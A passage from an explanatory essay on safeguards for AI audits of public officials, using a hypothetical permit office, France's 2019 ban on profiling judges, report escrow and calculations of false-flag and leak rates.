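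A city could use such a survey to ask staff whether their department head orders searches of particular colleagues. The city should never add noise to the misconduct flags themselves, because a random false flag on Keller would accuse an innocent person. Noise also wouldn't protect the AI from Brandt, who can't intimidate it but may be able to replace it with a more compliant system.

### France's ban on profiling judges

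A government can also forbid the analysis. In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. Three years earlier, the lawyer Michaël Benesty had used software to compare French judges' rulings on deportation orders and reported very large differences between judges in the same court.

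France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges from their rulings could lead to pressure on them or help people choose a court strategically. The dismissals of American immigration judges with high grant rates suggest that the danger is real. Preventing people from calculating a judge's grant rate makes it harder to remove the judge for it.

But reporters used the same kind of data to compare the fired judges with their colleagues. Under a ban like France's, publishing that comparison could be a crime. The French law concerns the reuse of court data, and it is less clear how far it limits a ministry that already holds its judges' files. If a government can still count rulings internally while outsiders can't, the ban does little to protect judges from the government and makes the government's misuse of the data harder to expose.

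The permit office could adopt a milder version and analyze only office-wide totals. The analysis would reveal that its officials refuse 70 percent of applications for late-night stalls, which may be an unfair policy, without naming anyone. But the totals could hide one official's prejudice. If eleven officials each refuse 40 of 100 applications from a community and Keller refuses 60 of 100, the office's rate rises only from 40 to about 42 percent.

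### The permit office with every safeguard

Suppose the city adopts the full set of safeguards and lets the AI name officials. In January the city fixes three rules that all account for the type of stall, and publishes their fingerprint. The AI will apply the rules to every decision the twelve officials make that year. In June, Brandt, still angry about the posters, asks for everything questionable in Keller's files. The AI asks for a complaint number and declines when he has none. The auditor's copy of the log records his request.

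At the end of the year, the AI examines all twelve officials. After adjusting for the late-night stalls, it finds that Keller's refusals match the office's usual rates, so it doesn't flag her. Brandt can still complain that Keller is too strict about late-night stalls, but the same data show that she is no stricter than her colleagues.

If Keller and three colleagues did discriminate, the AI flags all four and sends the reports through the escrow to the inspector general, the state auditor and the council committee. The escrow forwards each report at once if a trader has also complained about that official, and otherwise holds it until one does. Brandt can't withhold a colleague's report. If traders complain about all four and he dismisses only Keller, she can cite the other three reports and the published outcomes, which show four flags and one dismissal. If the only complaint comes from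 a friend of Brandt's who names Keller, the escrow releases her report alone. She would then need the sealed results for comparable colleagues, so the city should let her lawyer see them.

These safeguards would make Brandt's plan much harder, but he could still dismiss her on some other pretext, or without one if she serves at will. They also depend on honest people in the technology department, the auditor's office and the escrow, so a mayor who controls all three can make the safeguards ineffective without formally removing them.

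The safeguards also harm officials who have done nothing wrong. If each of the three rules has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, an office of twelve honest officials has a 30 percent chance of at least one false flag each year. At the leak rates given earlier and without escrow, the chance that a false flag becomes public is about 4 percent a year with one recipient and 9 percent with three.

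The city could reduce leaks by encrypting each report so that two of its three recipients must agree to open it. No single recipient could then leak an unopened report, but any two could block it. If each recipient still has a 40 percent chance of burying a report on an ally, the chance that the report is buried rises from 6 to 35 percent, nearly as high as with a single recipient.

Examining everyone creates a similar conflict. A search of all twelve officials is fairer to Keller than a search of her alone, but it builds a file on each of them that a later, less honest department head would inherit. The city can delete the individual results of officials who pass and keep only the totals. It can also limit the AI to records of permit decisions, excluding staff messages and door-pass logs. The AI would then miss a bribe that an official arranged by message, unless the favor also showed in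 the permits.
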